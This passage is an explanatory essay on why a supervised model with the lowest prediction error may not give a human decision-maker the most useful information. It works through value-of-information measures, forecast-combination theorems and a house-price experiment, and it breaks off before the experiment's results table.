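# Supervised models as information sources for human decision-makers: why the lowest prediction error need not give the most useful advice

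## What it means for a model to inform a person

A supervised model is a computer program that learns from past cases with known answers to predict the answer for a new case. Hospitals, courts and schools use such models, and the prediction is often only one of the things a person considers before deciding. A judge reads a risk score, then decides whether to release a defendant before trial. A nurse receives an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening condition. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reviews many systems of this kind and observes that developers benchmark most of them for predictive accuracy, with no mechanism to hold anyone accountable for better outcomes once the system is in use. It is hard to say what a model should be good at when its output goes to a person who has her own information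 and makes the decision.

### One patient, two sources of information

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses the running example of a physician deciding whether a patient should have a biopsy, an invasive procedure that removes tissue for examination. The physician has a chest radiograph, and a computer-vision model outputs a risk score, say 0.4, from the same image. Before deciding, she sees the score, but she has also talked to the patient and noticed things the image does not show.

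Guo and colleagues assign payoffs to a physician's choice of whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if the patient is healthy. No biopsy scores a fixed amount ε between 0 and 1, whether or not the patient is sick, which is a simplification. If the physician puts the probability of disease at p, a biopsy has an expected score of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so she should order one when p is greater than ε. With ε at 0.5, she should not order a biopsy if p is 0.4. But p is her own probability after everything she has observed, and what she saw in the consultation might raise it to 0.6, in which case she should. The model's prediction therefore affects the patient only if it moves p across the threshold.

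Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, write the same arrangement in a more general form:

- Y is the true state of the world, here whether the patient has the disease.
- H is everything the physician brings: training, experience, test results, the observation that the patient looks fatigued.
- A is the signal from the model, for example a probability that rests on patterns in a large archive of past records. A signal is anything a person can observe before deciding.
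- δ(H, A) is the physician's decision, as a function of both.

The expected loss that matters to patients is E[L(Y, δ(H, A))], where L measures how bad a decision is given the true state Y, and δ is how the physician combines H and A. A developer can change A but cannot directly control H or δ.

### What training makes small

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model to reduce its average prediction error, or loss, which measures how far its predictions on past cases are from the known answers. A common loss for yes-or-no questions is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true answer. For a patient who has the disease, a predicted probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, while 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.1 gives 2.30.

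By contrast, the expected log loss above depends only on the true answers and the model's predictions, not on H or δ. Two models can therefore have the same prediction error even if one repeats what the physician can see for herself and the other picks up what she would miss.

A model is well calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. Calibration lets the physician read a score as a probability, which she must do to compare it with a threshold. But a calibrated score can still be useless. If 5% of patients have a disease, a model that outputs 5% for every patient is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the physician tell one patient from another.

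A representation is the list of numbers a model uses to encode an input. A neural network computes these lists in its intermediate layers, and the distance between two lists can measure how similar the inputs are. A new case's nearest neighbour is the stored case whose list is closest to its own. A trained model can therefore supply both a score for a new scan and past patients whose scans have similar representations.

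### Lipton on informativeness

The classic statement of the problem is a short passage in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), which examines what people want when they ask for an "interpretable" model. Lipton found several motives in the literature, and they did not always agree. Some authors wanted grounds for trust, while others wanted clues about causes or a check on fairness. He also lists informativeness as a motive.

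Lipton describes two ways of using a supervised model. A decision rule can turn the output directly into an action, or human decision-makers can use the output as information. The model is trained the same way in both cases, to reduce error, but in the second case, he writes, "the real-world purpose is to provide useful information". The output is the most obvious source of that information, but Lipton suggests that some further procedure might get more from the model than the output provides.

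He uses an analogy to explain why one would want more. A PhD student asks her adviser where to submit a paper, and the adviser names one conference. Even if the adviser is intelligent and the answer is right, the reply doesn't let the student "meaningfully combine the advisor's knowledge with her own". Suppose the adviser chose that conference because its deadline is close, while the student knows that her experiments need two more months. With only the name, she can either follow the recommendation or ignore it. If she also hears the reason, she can reject the recommendation and still use the rest of the adviser's thinking.

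The student needs the adviser's reasons only because the adviser can be wrong and the student has facts that the adviser lacks. The analogy fits some model outputs better than others. A model that returns only the label "malignant" is much like the adviser who names one conference. A calibrated probability at least shows how strong the evidence is, so a physician can give 0.97 more weight than 0.55. But it does not show what the evidence is, so she cannot tell whether the probability is based on the same shadow on the image that already worried her.

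Lipton's medical example is a model that supports a diagnostic decision by pointing to similar cases. In the method he describes, the model compares the representation of the new case with those of stored cases, finds its nearest neighbours, and reports them along with the prediction. He credits the idea to a 1999 paper by Caruana and colleagues, and notes that doctors themselves often refer to case studies to support a planned treatment. The physician with the radiograph might see three earlier images with their biopsy results. She can then judge whether her patient really resembles those patients, though deciding which cases count as similar is itself hard.

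Nothing in those three images shows how the model computes its score. Lipton makes the general point that an interpretation can be informative without explaining a model's inner workings. He separates transparency, which is an understanding of the mechanism, from post-hoc explanation, which is whatever else one can extract from a model after training. His main evidence that post-hoc explanation doesn't require transparency comes from people. The reasons a person gives for a decision probably don't describe what happened in her brain, but other people still find them useful.

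If Lipton is right, a developer can inform a doctor without giving up an accurate but opaque model. But an explanation with no tie to the model's mechanism can be plausible and wrong, and Lipton warns that developers who tune explanations to satisfy users may mislead them, deliberately or not. He compares this to hiring and college admissions, where praise for "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination. He therefore asks anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation to set a clear objective and show evidence that the explanation achieves it. For the doctor, the natural objective is better decisions about biopsies, whether or not she likes the explanation.

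### Why people ask for more than predictions

Informativeness is one example of what Lipton thinks the usual scores for supervised models miss. Those scores need only predictions and true answers. Because people also ask for interpretations, he infers that the scores leave out something they care about. In his account, people want interpretability when the formal training objective doesn't match the real consequences of using the model.

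A 2015 study by Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted the probability of death from pneumonia. The model assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This prediction was correct, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively and fewer of them had died. But using it for triage would have been dangerous, since a hospital that followed the score would have given asthma patients less of the care that had kept them alive. No measure of prediction error on the historical records would reveal this problem, but a doctor who could see that asthma lowered the score might well have spotted it.

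When people ask for interpretations of a model, that is a reason to check whether its objective leaves something out, but sometimes nothing is missing. Lipton himself notes that a person may simply feel more at ease with a model she understands, even if the understanding serves no obvious purpose.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, reached a similar view a year later with a different term. They trace the need for interpretability to "incompleteness" in the formal statement of the problem, and they take care to separate this from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify that uncertainty and reason about it. Incompleteness is a gap that nobody has quantified. They give five scenarios:

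- A scientist wants knowledge, and has no complete way of stating what knowledge is.
- A system is too complex for anyone to list all the ways in which it might fail.
- A lender wants a fair model, and the notion of fairness is too abstract to encode fully.
- The algorithm optimises a stand-in for the real goal, as when a clinical system aims at cholesterol control and takes no account of whether patients will stick to the treatment.
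- Two goals conflict, such as privacy and prediction quality, and the exact trade-off is unknown.

Lipton's mismatch is closest to the cholesterol case, although his own examples also include ethical ones. Incompleteness is broader because it also covers situations in which no one has a real objective to compare with the formal one. Lipton also expects more from explanations than Doshi-Velez and Kim do. He thinks interpretations serve objectives that people consider important but struggle to model formally, while Doshi-Velez and Kim expect explanations to make the effects of the gaps visible.

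In the biopsy case, the training objective omits the physician, but her needs may still be possible to formalize. Guo and colleagues treat an explanation as a signal and assess it by its value of information, roughly how much it could improve a stated decision. Their method requires only a definable true state and uncertainty about that state when the decision is due. Diagnosis usually meets both conditions, unlike "scientific understanding". Researchers can therefore formalize a good part of the gap in the medical case, but they can't derive δ, the way actual physicians respond, on paper. For that, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend that a system meant to help doctors diagnose be tested on doctors performing diagnoses.

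### Three uses of a model

Much of the confusion about what makes a good model comes from running together three arrangements that call for different things.

Some models produce outputs that take effect without human intervention, as in ad serving and the sorting of mail by postal code. Doshi-Velez and Kim, who give these examples, see no need for explanation in such systems, either because a bad result has no serious consequences or because people have studied and validated the problem well enough to trust the system despite its imperfections. For these systems, a low prediction error, with each kind of mistake weighted by the harm it does, is close to the right target.

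A model can also handle some cases and pass the rest to a human expert. Researchers call the study of such systems learning to defer (*To Defer or Not to Defer?*, 2026). A simple version passes on every case where the model's confidence is low. Liu and colleagues explain that training the predictor and the deferral rule together can work better, because the rule can then account for how well the expert is likely to do. For example, Constantin (2026) reported in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that the Berlin company Vara had obtained European clearance for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. According to Vara, at least one radiologist still reads every other examination.

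Deferral divides the cases between the model and the expert without combining their information about any single case. Amin and colleagues point out that in the deferral literature the model hands the decision to the expert without sharing any of its information, and that the methods take the expert's way of deciding as given.

In the remaining arrangement, the model informs a person, who decides every case. The biopsy example used this arrangement, and everything that follows is about it. One commercial product of this type, a2z-Drafter, lists findings on CT scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis and helps draft the radiology report. Its maker, a2z Radiology AI, states that the interpreting physician independently reviews the complete study and remains responsible for the diagnosis. The survey *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) describes systems that give only a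 prediction, which the user can follow or ignore, and others that add the model's uncertainty, an explanation of the prediction, or information about the model and its training data. Some designers withhold the prediction to leave as much of the decision as possible to the person.

The same software can be used in more than one of these arrangements. Vara, for example, offers its product for decision support, for independent second reading of mammograms and for autonomous triage. The use depends on the clinic's procedure as much as on the model, and readers cannot tell from a test-set error rate which use the clinic intends.

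Liu and colleagues choose between arrangements by asking whether a person must keep control of the final decision and whether that person is likely to have information that the model lacks. These questions separate two situations in which a model informs a person. In the first, the person must sign off for reasons of liability or accountability but has nothing to add to the model's data. The practical task is then to get her to accept good advice as often as possible, and the model's accuracy again matters most. In the second, the person knows something the model doesn't. The physician with the radiograph has examined the patient, while the model has only the image, so she needs an output that she can weigh against what she found.

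## Why a model with fewer errors can be less useful

Weather forecasters have long faced a version of this problem. In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) distinguished a forecast's quality, meaning how closely it matches what happens, from its value, meaning the benefit decision-makers get from using it. Prediction error measures quality. A physician treating a patient cares about value, which must be defined as exactly as prediction error before the two can be compared.

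### The value of a signal

Amin and colleagues define the value of a signal as the difference between two expected losses. One is the loss of an ideal decision-maker who knows only how common each state of the world is, and who therefore makes the same decision every time. The other is the loss of an ideal decision-maker who sees the signal S first and responds to it in the best possible way:

v(S) = min_d E[L(Y, d)] − min_δ E[L(Y, δ(S))]

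In this formula, d is a single fixed decision, and δ is a rule that picks a decision for each value of S. v(S) can't be negative, because someone who sees S can always ignore it. It is also an upper limit on the gain from seeing S, and a person who uses S badly will gain less.

In the biopsy example, higher scores are better, so a model's value is the gain in expected score. Suppose that 30% of patients have the disease, that ε is 0.5, and that the physician knows nothing else about the patient. Without a model, she orders no biopsies and scores 0.5 per patient. Suppose a calibrated model gives a probability of 0.7 to a fifth of the patients and 0.2 to the rest. She orders biopsies for that fifth and scores 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.54, so the model is worth 0.04 per patient. A different calibrated model might give 0.2 to half the patients and 0.4 to the other half. It separates higher-risk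 patients from lower-risk ones, but both probabilities are below the threshold of 0.5, so she still orders no biopsies and the model is worth nothing for this decision.

With two common losses, v(S) turns into a familiar statistic:

- Under squared loss, (Y − d)², the value is Var(Y) − E[Var(Y | S)]. This is the variance in Y that S removes on average.
- Under log loss, the value is the mutual information I(Y; S), which is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and a signal that settles the result of a fair coin toss is worth one bit.

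A physician who already has her own information H gains only what the model adds to it. Amin and colleagues call this the marginal value:

v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

Here v(A, H) is the value of having both signals. When a new version of a model does better on a fixed test set, they read the improvement as evidence that v(A) has risen. But the right measure for a model that assists someone is v(A | H), and they prove that one can infer very little about it from v(A), because the ratio v(A | H)/v(A) can take any value from zero upwards, depending on the problem.

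The ratio could be below one because the model may repeat things the physician knows. A ratio above one means that the two signals are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. The physician and the model each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't, and they rely on different evidence, so their mistakes are independent. The probability of disease is 6.5% after one flag, which is too low to justify a risky treatment, and 83.1% after two. In 100,000 patients, both would flag 49 of the 100 who are ill and about 10 who are healthy. If treatment requires a probability above 50%, neither signal alone ever changes a patient's treatment, but the two together do.

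### Accuracy the doctor already has

A doctor faces 100 yes-or-no cases, 80 that she finds easy and 20 that she finds hard, with the two answers equally common in each group. She gets all the easy cases right. She recognises the hard ones and guesses, getting 10 of them right on average. Model A is also right on all the easy cases and no better than a coin toss on the hard ones. Model B is always right on the hard cases but no better than a coin toss on the easy ones.

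| | Correct on the 80 easy cases | Correct on the 20 hard cases | Accuracy alone | Accuracy of the doctor with this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 80 | 10 | 90% | |
| Model A | 80 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| Model B | 40 | 20 | 60% | 100% |

A developer who compared the two models on a test set would choose Model A. If the loss is the share of wrong answers, a fixed answer has a loss of 0.5, so v(A) is 0.4 for Model A and 0.1 for Model B. But Model A has a marginal value of zero for the doctor, because it agrees with her when she is sure and is no better than chance when she is guessing. Model B has a marginal value of 0.1, the largest improvement possible for her.

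The doctor reaches 100% only because she knows which cases are hard, which is a fairly demanding condition. Suppose she didn't know, and had only her own answers and Model B's. The two would agree on 50 cases and both be right on all of them. They would disagree on the other 50, and the doctor would be right on 40 of those. Her best policy would be to keep her own answer every time, which leaves her at 90%. Model B would then add nothing to her accuracy, although she could still use it to judge how confident to be, since she could be certain after an agreement and only 80% sure after a disagreement. The marginal value of a model therefore depends on what the doctor knows about her own reliability as well as what she knows about the patient.

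Real models can be redundant in this way. Amin and colleagues mention a model that mainly summarises the same X-ray an expert is reading. Such a model may be very useful to someone who can't read X-rays but almost useless to the expert. The researchers add that if a model's test-set results improve because it has got better at the redundant part, the improvement does little for the expert. In a standard example from weather forecasting, CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research partnership, describes a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season as high in quality but low in value, because everyone already expects clear skies there.

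### Accuracy where no decision changes

A model's advice can be redundant only if the person using it has information of her own. But even if she has none, a model with fewer errors can be less useful to her if the distinctions it gets right don't affect what she does.

Consider two calibrated forecasts of an event that happens half the time. Forecast F gives a probability of 20% or 80%, equally often. Forecast G gives 100% a fifth of the time and 37.5% otherwise. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. For a calibrated forecast, cases with probability p contribute p(1 − p) on average, so the scores are:

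- F: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16
- G: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × (0.375 × 0.625) = 0.1875

F has less error than G. Its log loss is also lower, about 0.50 against 0.53, and someone who had to answer yes or no would be right 80% of the time with F and 70% with G. But F is no use to a person who acts only when the probability is above 90%, because its predicted probabilities never exceed 80%. With G, that person would act in a fifth of cases and be right every time.

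The scoring rule from the biopsy example, with ε again as the threshold for acting, shows who should prefer which forecast. These are the gains over having no forecast:

| Threshold ε | Value of F | Value of G |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.02 |

F is worth at least as much as G below a threshold of two thirds, and G is worth more above it.

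Meteorologists describe the threshold as a cost/loss ratio. *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services* (Doswell and Brooks, 1998) gives the example of a fruit grower who can spray the trees with water when a freeze is coming. Spraying has a cost C, and failing to spray before a freeze brings a loss L. *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, from the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, states that a user should act when the probability of the harmful event is above C/L. So a grower who can spray cheaply and has a valuable crop should act on a small risk, while a grower whose spraying costs nearly as much as the loss it would prevent should wait for near certainty. The two growers therefore want the forecast to be informative around different probabilities.

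According to Doswell and Brooks, Murphy and Ehrendorfer argued in 1987 that one can usually get a single fixed relationship between accuracy and value only by making several simplifying assumptions. One difficulty is that no single number fully describes accuracy, even for yes-or-no forecasts of a yes-or-no event. For example, a forecaster can correctly predict a larger share of freezes just by predicting freezes more often. Her accuracy improves on that measure, but a grower for whom false alarms are expensive is worse off.

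ECMWF's *Predictability and economic value*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, expresses the same point in a formula. Let o be how often the event occurs, h the share of events that the forecast catches, f the share of non-events that set off a false alarm, and α the user's cost/loss ratio. For a user with α above o, the formula implies a saving, in units of L, of

h · o · (1 − α) − f · (1 − o) · α

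With α at 0.9, acting whenever G predicts 100% means h is 0.4 and f is 0, for a saving of 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.02, as in the table. Acting whenever F predicts 80% means h is 0.8 and f is 0.2. This catches twice as many events, for a gain of 0.04, but the false alarms lose 0.09. The net saving is −0.05, so this user should ignore F.

NOAA found a pattern of this kind when it compared two real forecasting systems, a single run of a weather model and an ensemble, which is a set of runs from slightly different starting conditions that together give probabilities. For forecasts 24 hours ahead, most users could get more value from the ensemble. The exceptions were users whose loss was between about two and five times their cost, which corresponds to action thresholds between 20% and 50%. However, Doswell and Brooks think it unlikely that value would rise for most users while accuracy fell.

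That expectation has a good basis. If users' thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average value would be 0.045 for F and about 0.031 for G, exactly half of 0.09 and 0.0625, the amounts by which F and G improve on the Brier score of someone who always says 50%. So the Brier score does measure usefulness, but as an average over users with evenly spread thresholds. ECMWF's *Decisions decisions* credits Murphy with an early result about this average, from 1966. Roulston and Smith (2002), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory*, show that log loss is equivalent to the expected returns of a gambler who places bets in proportion to the forecast probabilities. A physician deciding about biopsies has one threshold, or a small range of them, so she could reasonably prefer the forecast with the worse score.

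In 1951, the statistician David Blackwell showed when one signal is better than another for everybody, in work on comparing "experiments", his term for signals. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) defines one signal as more informative than another if it is at least as useful in every decision problem and for every prior belief. Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when the weaker signal can be produced by adding noise to the stronger one. Adding noise mixes cases together, so the resulting probabilities are averages of the original ones. Averages of 20% and 80% cannot reach 100%, and averages of 37.5% and 100% cannot be as low as 20%, so neither F nor G is more informative than the other.

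According to the textbook, Blackwell's ordering is so strict that it leaves most pairs of signals unranked. Prediction error ranks every pair, but its ranking of the pairs that Blackwell's ordering leaves open depends on an assumed mix of users.

### A probability that leaves out what the doctor needed

A model can also have the lowest error possible for its input and still leave out information the person could have used, because a model usually compresses its input into a probability.

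Let X and H be the results of two independent fair coin tosses, each recorded as 0 or 1. Let Y be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match (the "exclusive or", or xor, of X and H). A model receives X and has to predict Y. Whatever X is, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the best possible model reports 50% every time. Its log loss is 0.69, the same as for a model with no input. But someone who knows H and is shown X can work out Y with certainty. In terms of the definitions, X has a value of zero alone and a marginal value of one bit for her, while the probability computed from X has a value of zero to anyone.

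Slow blood clotting on a test is the intended effect in a patient taking the blood thinner warfarin, but a warning sign in a patient who takes no blood thinner. A normal result is reassuring for the second patient but suggests that the first is getting too little warfarin. Suppose a model receives the test result but not the list of medicines, and is trained to predict whether something is wrong. If the two kinds of patient are about equally common, its output may barely change with the test result. A doctor who knows what the patient takes would learn far more from the test result than from the model's output.

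Amin and colleagues use a noisy version of the xor example to prove that the ratio v(A | H)/v(A) has no upper limit. Two independent sources of noise can flip the model's signal, and the person can see only one of them. If the hidden noise flips the signal 10% of the time and the visible noise flips it 40% of the time, the signal matches Y in only 58% of cases. Once she corrects for the visible flips, it matches Y in 90%. Under log loss, this makes the model about 29 times as valuable to her as it is alone. The ratio grows without limit as the 40% approaches 50%. To get ratios below one, they assume the person already has the model's signal in some share of cases and has no information in the rest.

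This also shows a limit to Blackwell's ordering, because a signal that is better for every user with no other information can be worse for a user who has some. For example, another signal, W, that matches Y 51% of the time with independent noise is slightly useful to someone with no other information, while X is useless to them. Someone who knows H would much rather have X.

Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024), in *Comparisons of Signals*, asked when one signal is more valuable than another regardless of what a person wants and what other signals she has. Under their "reveal-or-refine" condition, each possible output of the better signal must reveal either the true state or the other signal's output. A hospital that replaces one risk model with another can rarely be sure that the new model meets this condition. The new score may have a lower error and may even be more informative in Blackwell's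 sense, but if nobody can recover the old score from it, a physician with certain private information could be worse off. Giving her both scores would meet the condition, but she would have more to read.

### When the probability is enough

However, if a person knows nothing relevant beyond the model's inputs X, and the model reports the true conditional probability P(Y | X), she needs nothing else from it to make the best decision about Y. Here, P(Y | X) is the actual frequency of the disease among patients with those inputs.

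*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an ideal decision-maker who picks the option with the highest expected payoff, given her probabilities for the possible states after seeing the signal. The signal affects her choice only by changing those probabilities. If her own information H adds nothing once X is known, then P(Y | X, H) equals P(Y | X), and the model has already given her the probability she would have worked out from everything available. Even if she also looked at the scan, the similar past cases and the model's internal representation, her best decision would be the same.

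The reply also justifies the usual way of training. Both log loss and squared loss are lowest when the model reports P(Y | X), so a developer who minimizes either loss gets the output with the highest value for every threshold. This case does occur, perhaps often. It roughly describes someone who must sign off on a decision but has only the model's data to go on.

The three examples each break one of the conditions. In the xor example the model reports the true conditional probability, but the person knows H, which isn't among the inputs. With F and G, the person knows nothing extra. If both forecasts come from the same inputs, at most one of them can be the true conditional probability, and a model that reported it would be at least as good as either for every user. If they come from different inputs, each might make the best possible use of its own, but neither the reply nor a lower error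 shows which inputs are worth having.

The example of the doctor and her 100 cases has two readings. If she knows the answer to the 80 easy cases from talking to patients, she has information that Model B lacks, and the condition on the person fails. But she and both models may all be using the same scans. Since she gets 80 of them right and Model B gets the other 20 right, the scans must contain enough information to answer all 100. A model that reported the true conditional probability would then be right every time. Models A and B both fall short of that, so the condition on the model fails. In this second reading, minimizing prediction error is still a good goal, but comparing prediction errors is a poor way to choose between models that haven't reached it.

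The reply also assumes that the consequences of a "decision about Y" depend only on Y. A physician may need only the probability of cancer to decide whether to order a biopsy, but she needs a different prediction, or the image, to decide where to put the needle.

So the reply holds, but it's hard to tell from a test-set score whether its conditions are met. A model can have a low error on past cases without having reached the true conditional probability, and comparing its predictions with outcomes doesn't reveal what the physician knows.

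### Two calibrated forecasts and no record of how they fit together

A physician might avoid these problems by using a simple rule to combine her judgement with the model's. If both are calibrated, she could average the two probabilities or go with whichever is further from 50%. Ideally, such a rule would achieve complementarity, which means doing better than either the person or the model alone, or would at least never do harm.

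In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) study fixed rules for combining forecasts. Two or more forecasters, human or machine, each give a calibrated probability for a yes-or-no question, and the rule turns these probabilities into a "yes" or "no". Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if, in every possible setting, it is right at least as often as the least accurate forecaster. This is a much weaker requirement than complementarity, yet they prove that every rule that meets it essentially always follows the same forecaster. The only real exception is that the rule may depart from that forecaster when another reports a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

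A small example, built by the method of their proof, shows how averaging a doctor's and a model's probabilities can be less accurate than using the model alone. Of 17 patients, 14 are ill and 3 are healthy. The doctor can't tell the 3 healthy patients from 12 of the ill ones, so she gives all 15 a 0.8 probability of being ill. She is certain that the other 2 are ill. The model doesn't distinguish the 3 healthy patients from those 2, so it gives these 5 a probability of 0.4 and the other 12 a probability of 1. Both are calibrated. If a probability above 0.5 counts as a prediction of illness, the doctor predicts that everyone is ill and is right on 14. The model is right on 15, because its only errors are the 2 ill patients it gives 0.4. Averaging gives the healthy patients 0.6 and every ill patient at least 0.7, so it also predicts that everyone is ill and is right on only 14.

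In a second group of 17 patients, the doctor and the model swap roles. Over all 34 patients, each is right on 29. Averaging the two is right on 28, fewer than either alone.

In this case, the two forecasts together determine whether each patient is ill. Every patient who gets 0.8 from one forecaster and 0.4 from the other is healthy, and all the others are ill. Someone who knew this could classify all 34 correctly, so the model's marginal value for this doctor is as large as it could be. But she couldn't learn this pattern from the probabilities alone. Calibration guarantees that 80% of the patients to whom she gives 0.8 are ill, but that rate need not hold among those to whom the model gives 0.4, who are all healthy here.

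For the same reason, a very confident forecast is not enough. Peng and colleagues point out that a calibrated forecast of 0.95 may be far from calibrated given the other forecast. Only a calibrated forecast of exactly 0 or 1 is safe, because no further evidence can change it. Peng and colleagues suggest making one party responsible for the decision and letting the other correct only obvious mistakes. The doctor with 80 easy cases could let Model B decide and overrule it whenever she is certain, and together they would get all 100 cases right.

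The conditions of the theorem matter as much as its conclusion:

- The question has two possible answers, and the measure of success is the share of correct ones. Peng and colleagues say that the result doesn't obviously extend to questions with more answers.
- The combination rule is deterministic and uses nothing but the reported probabilities.
- The forecasters are calibrated, but nobody assumes anything about how their forecasts relate to each other.
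- A rule fails if there is any setting in which it does worse than every forecaster, however unusual that setting may be.

The last of these limits the theorem, which rules out a guarantee but doesn't show how often averaging does harm in hospitals. The result also depends on the measure of success. Peng and colleagues note that under squared loss, averaging the probabilities always does at least as well as the worst forecaster, and they leave open whether complementarity is possible for losses other than the share of wrong answers. For the 34 patients, averaging produces more wrong answers but better probabilities, with the Brier score falling from about 0.106 for the doctor or the model alone to about 0.081.

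The theorem applies to a physician only if she behaves like such a rule, forming her own probability, reading the model's and combining the two into a decision without knowing how they are related. Peng and colleagues think that many systems put people in roughly this position because they only display a probability. Their result doesn't depend on human error, since even someone who calculated perfectly couldn't provide the guarantee from two calibrated probabilities. People who treat overlapping evidence as independent, an error called correlation neglect, face a further difficulty.

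Peng and colleagues find two features that allow other methods of combining predictions to succeed. The first is independence. By Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, if jurors vote independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority is right more often than any single juror. A doctor and a model that use the same scan are unlikely to make independent mistakes, and there is no simple way to make their mistakes independent. The second is knowledge of how the forecasts and outcomes vary together, which methods that learn when to defer to an expert rely on. For a doctor and a model, this requires records of the doctor's judgement, the model's output and the eventual diagnosis for the same patients.

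## Measuring what a model adds to a person's knowledge

A doctor cannot write down everything she knows, so nobody can directly compute what a model would add to her knowledge. Guo and colleagues, in their paper on information complementarities, use her recorded decisions as a stand-in for that knowledge. They reason that any information a person uses should eventually show up as variation in her decisions. If a doctor orders more biopsies for patients who look fatigued, her orders carry some information about fatigue, even if nobody recorded which patients looked fatigued.

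Their measure is an estimate of marginal value, which they call agent-complementary information value, or ACIV:

ACIV(V; D) = R(D ∪ V) − R(D)

D stands for the person's decisions and V for the new signal, such as a model's output. R is the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees only the variables in brackets.

### From recorded decisions to a number

The estimate takes four steps:

1. Collect past cases that include the person's decision, the signal and the eventual outcome.
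2. Fit one predictor of the outcome on the decisions alone, and another on the decisions plus the signal.
3. For each case, find the option with the highest expected payoff according to each predictor.
4. Score both options against the actual outcome, and average the difference over all cases.

The analyst should test both predictors on cases she did not use to fit them. Otherwise, an overfitted predictor can make the signal look more valuable than it is.

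Guo and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a person deciding whether to take an umbrella. The right choice scores 0, carrying an umbrella on a dry day scores −50, and getting caught in the rain without one scores −100. With these payoffs, she should take the umbrella when the chance of rain is above one third. Suppose that it rains on 30 of 100 days, and that a model forecasts "wet" or "dry" each morning:

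| Her choice | Forecast | Days | Days with rain | Chance of rain | Best choice given both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | Wet | 20 | 12 | 60% | Umbrella |
| Umbrella | Dry | 20 | 8 | 40% | Umbrella |
| No umbrella | Wet | 10 | 6 | 60% | Umbrella |
| No umbrella | Dry | 50 | 4 | 8% | No umbrella |

An ideal decision-maker who saw only her choices would copy them, since it rains on 50% of the days when she takes the umbrella and on 17% of the days when she doesn't. Copying them loses 50 on each of 20 dry days and 100 on each of 10 rainy days, so R(D) is −20 per day. An ideal decision-maker who also saw the forecast would take an umbrella on the 10 days in the third row as well. This raises the average to −16, so the ACIV of the forecast is 4 per day.

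The forecast is worth more to someone who has no other information. Without the forecast, that person's best policy is never to take an umbrella, which scores −30 per day. Following the forecast scores −18, so the forecast alone is worth 12. This is slightly more than the 10 that her choices are worth, but the forecast adds only 4 when combined with them.

R(D) can differ from the score the person achieved. If she had done the opposite every day, she would have scored −45, but an ideal decision-maker could still score −20 by reversing each of her choices. ACIV therefore measures information missing from her decisions and leaves out anything she could gain by using her own information better.

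### Single cases and single features

ACIV averages the gain over all cases. Guo and colleagues also define an instance-level version, ILIV, which averages it only over cases where the signal took a particular value. On the 30 days with a "wet" forecast, the ideal decision-maker loses 1,000 in total without the forecast and 600 with it, so a "wet" forecast is worth about 13.3 per day. A "dry" forecast is worth nothing because it never changes the choice.

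The definition also covers false information. If someone reported "wet" on days when the forecast was "dry", the ideal decision-maker would take an umbrella every time and do about 27 per day worse than with no forecast. Guo and colleagues need the definition to cover such cases when they explain individual predictions, because a prediction from only some of a model's inputs can mislead.

They build their explanation on SHAP, a widely used method that takes the difference between a model's prediction for one case and its average prediction, and divides it among the input features. SHAP calculates each feature's share by averaging its effect over different combinations of the other features. In their housing data, for example, 2,480 square feet of living area added $35,200 to one model's predicted price for a house.

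Their variant, ILIV-SHAP, divides the information value of the prediction among the features instead. For each combination of features, the analyst finds what the model would predict from those features alone. She then computes how much an ideal decision-maker who already has the person's judgement would gain from using that partial prediction. A feature's score is the average increase in this gain when the feature is added to a combination. If the person's judgement already accounts for a large living area, a prediction that reflects it adds little, so living area could have a large SHAP value and an ILIV-SHAP value near zero.

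### An experiment with house prices

Guo and colleagues tested both measures in a preregistered online experiment with 421 participants in the United States. Each participant guessed the sale prices of 12 houses drawn at random from a set of 733 in Ames, Iowa. Participants then saw a model's prediction for each house and could revise their guess. More accurate guesses earned a larger bonus.

Participants saw six features of each house: year of construction, living area, garage capacity, number of fireplaces, year of remodelling, and a rating of the material and finish. The researchers relabelled the last two as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaled their values, so that participants would find them hard to interpret.

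One model used all six features, with noise added to reduce its accuracy, and the other used only the four that participants could understand. The six-feature model was off by 14.30% of the price on average, and the four-feature model by 14.51%. Their ACIVs differed much more, at 4.61 and 2.00 percentage points of error.

Some participants saw only the prediction, some also saw SHAP values, and others saw SHAP values with highlights on the features that had high ILIV-SHAP values. The researchers computed these values from guesses that they had collected earlier. The table gives the average fall in absolute percentage error between the first and second guesses, in percentage points with 95% intervals:

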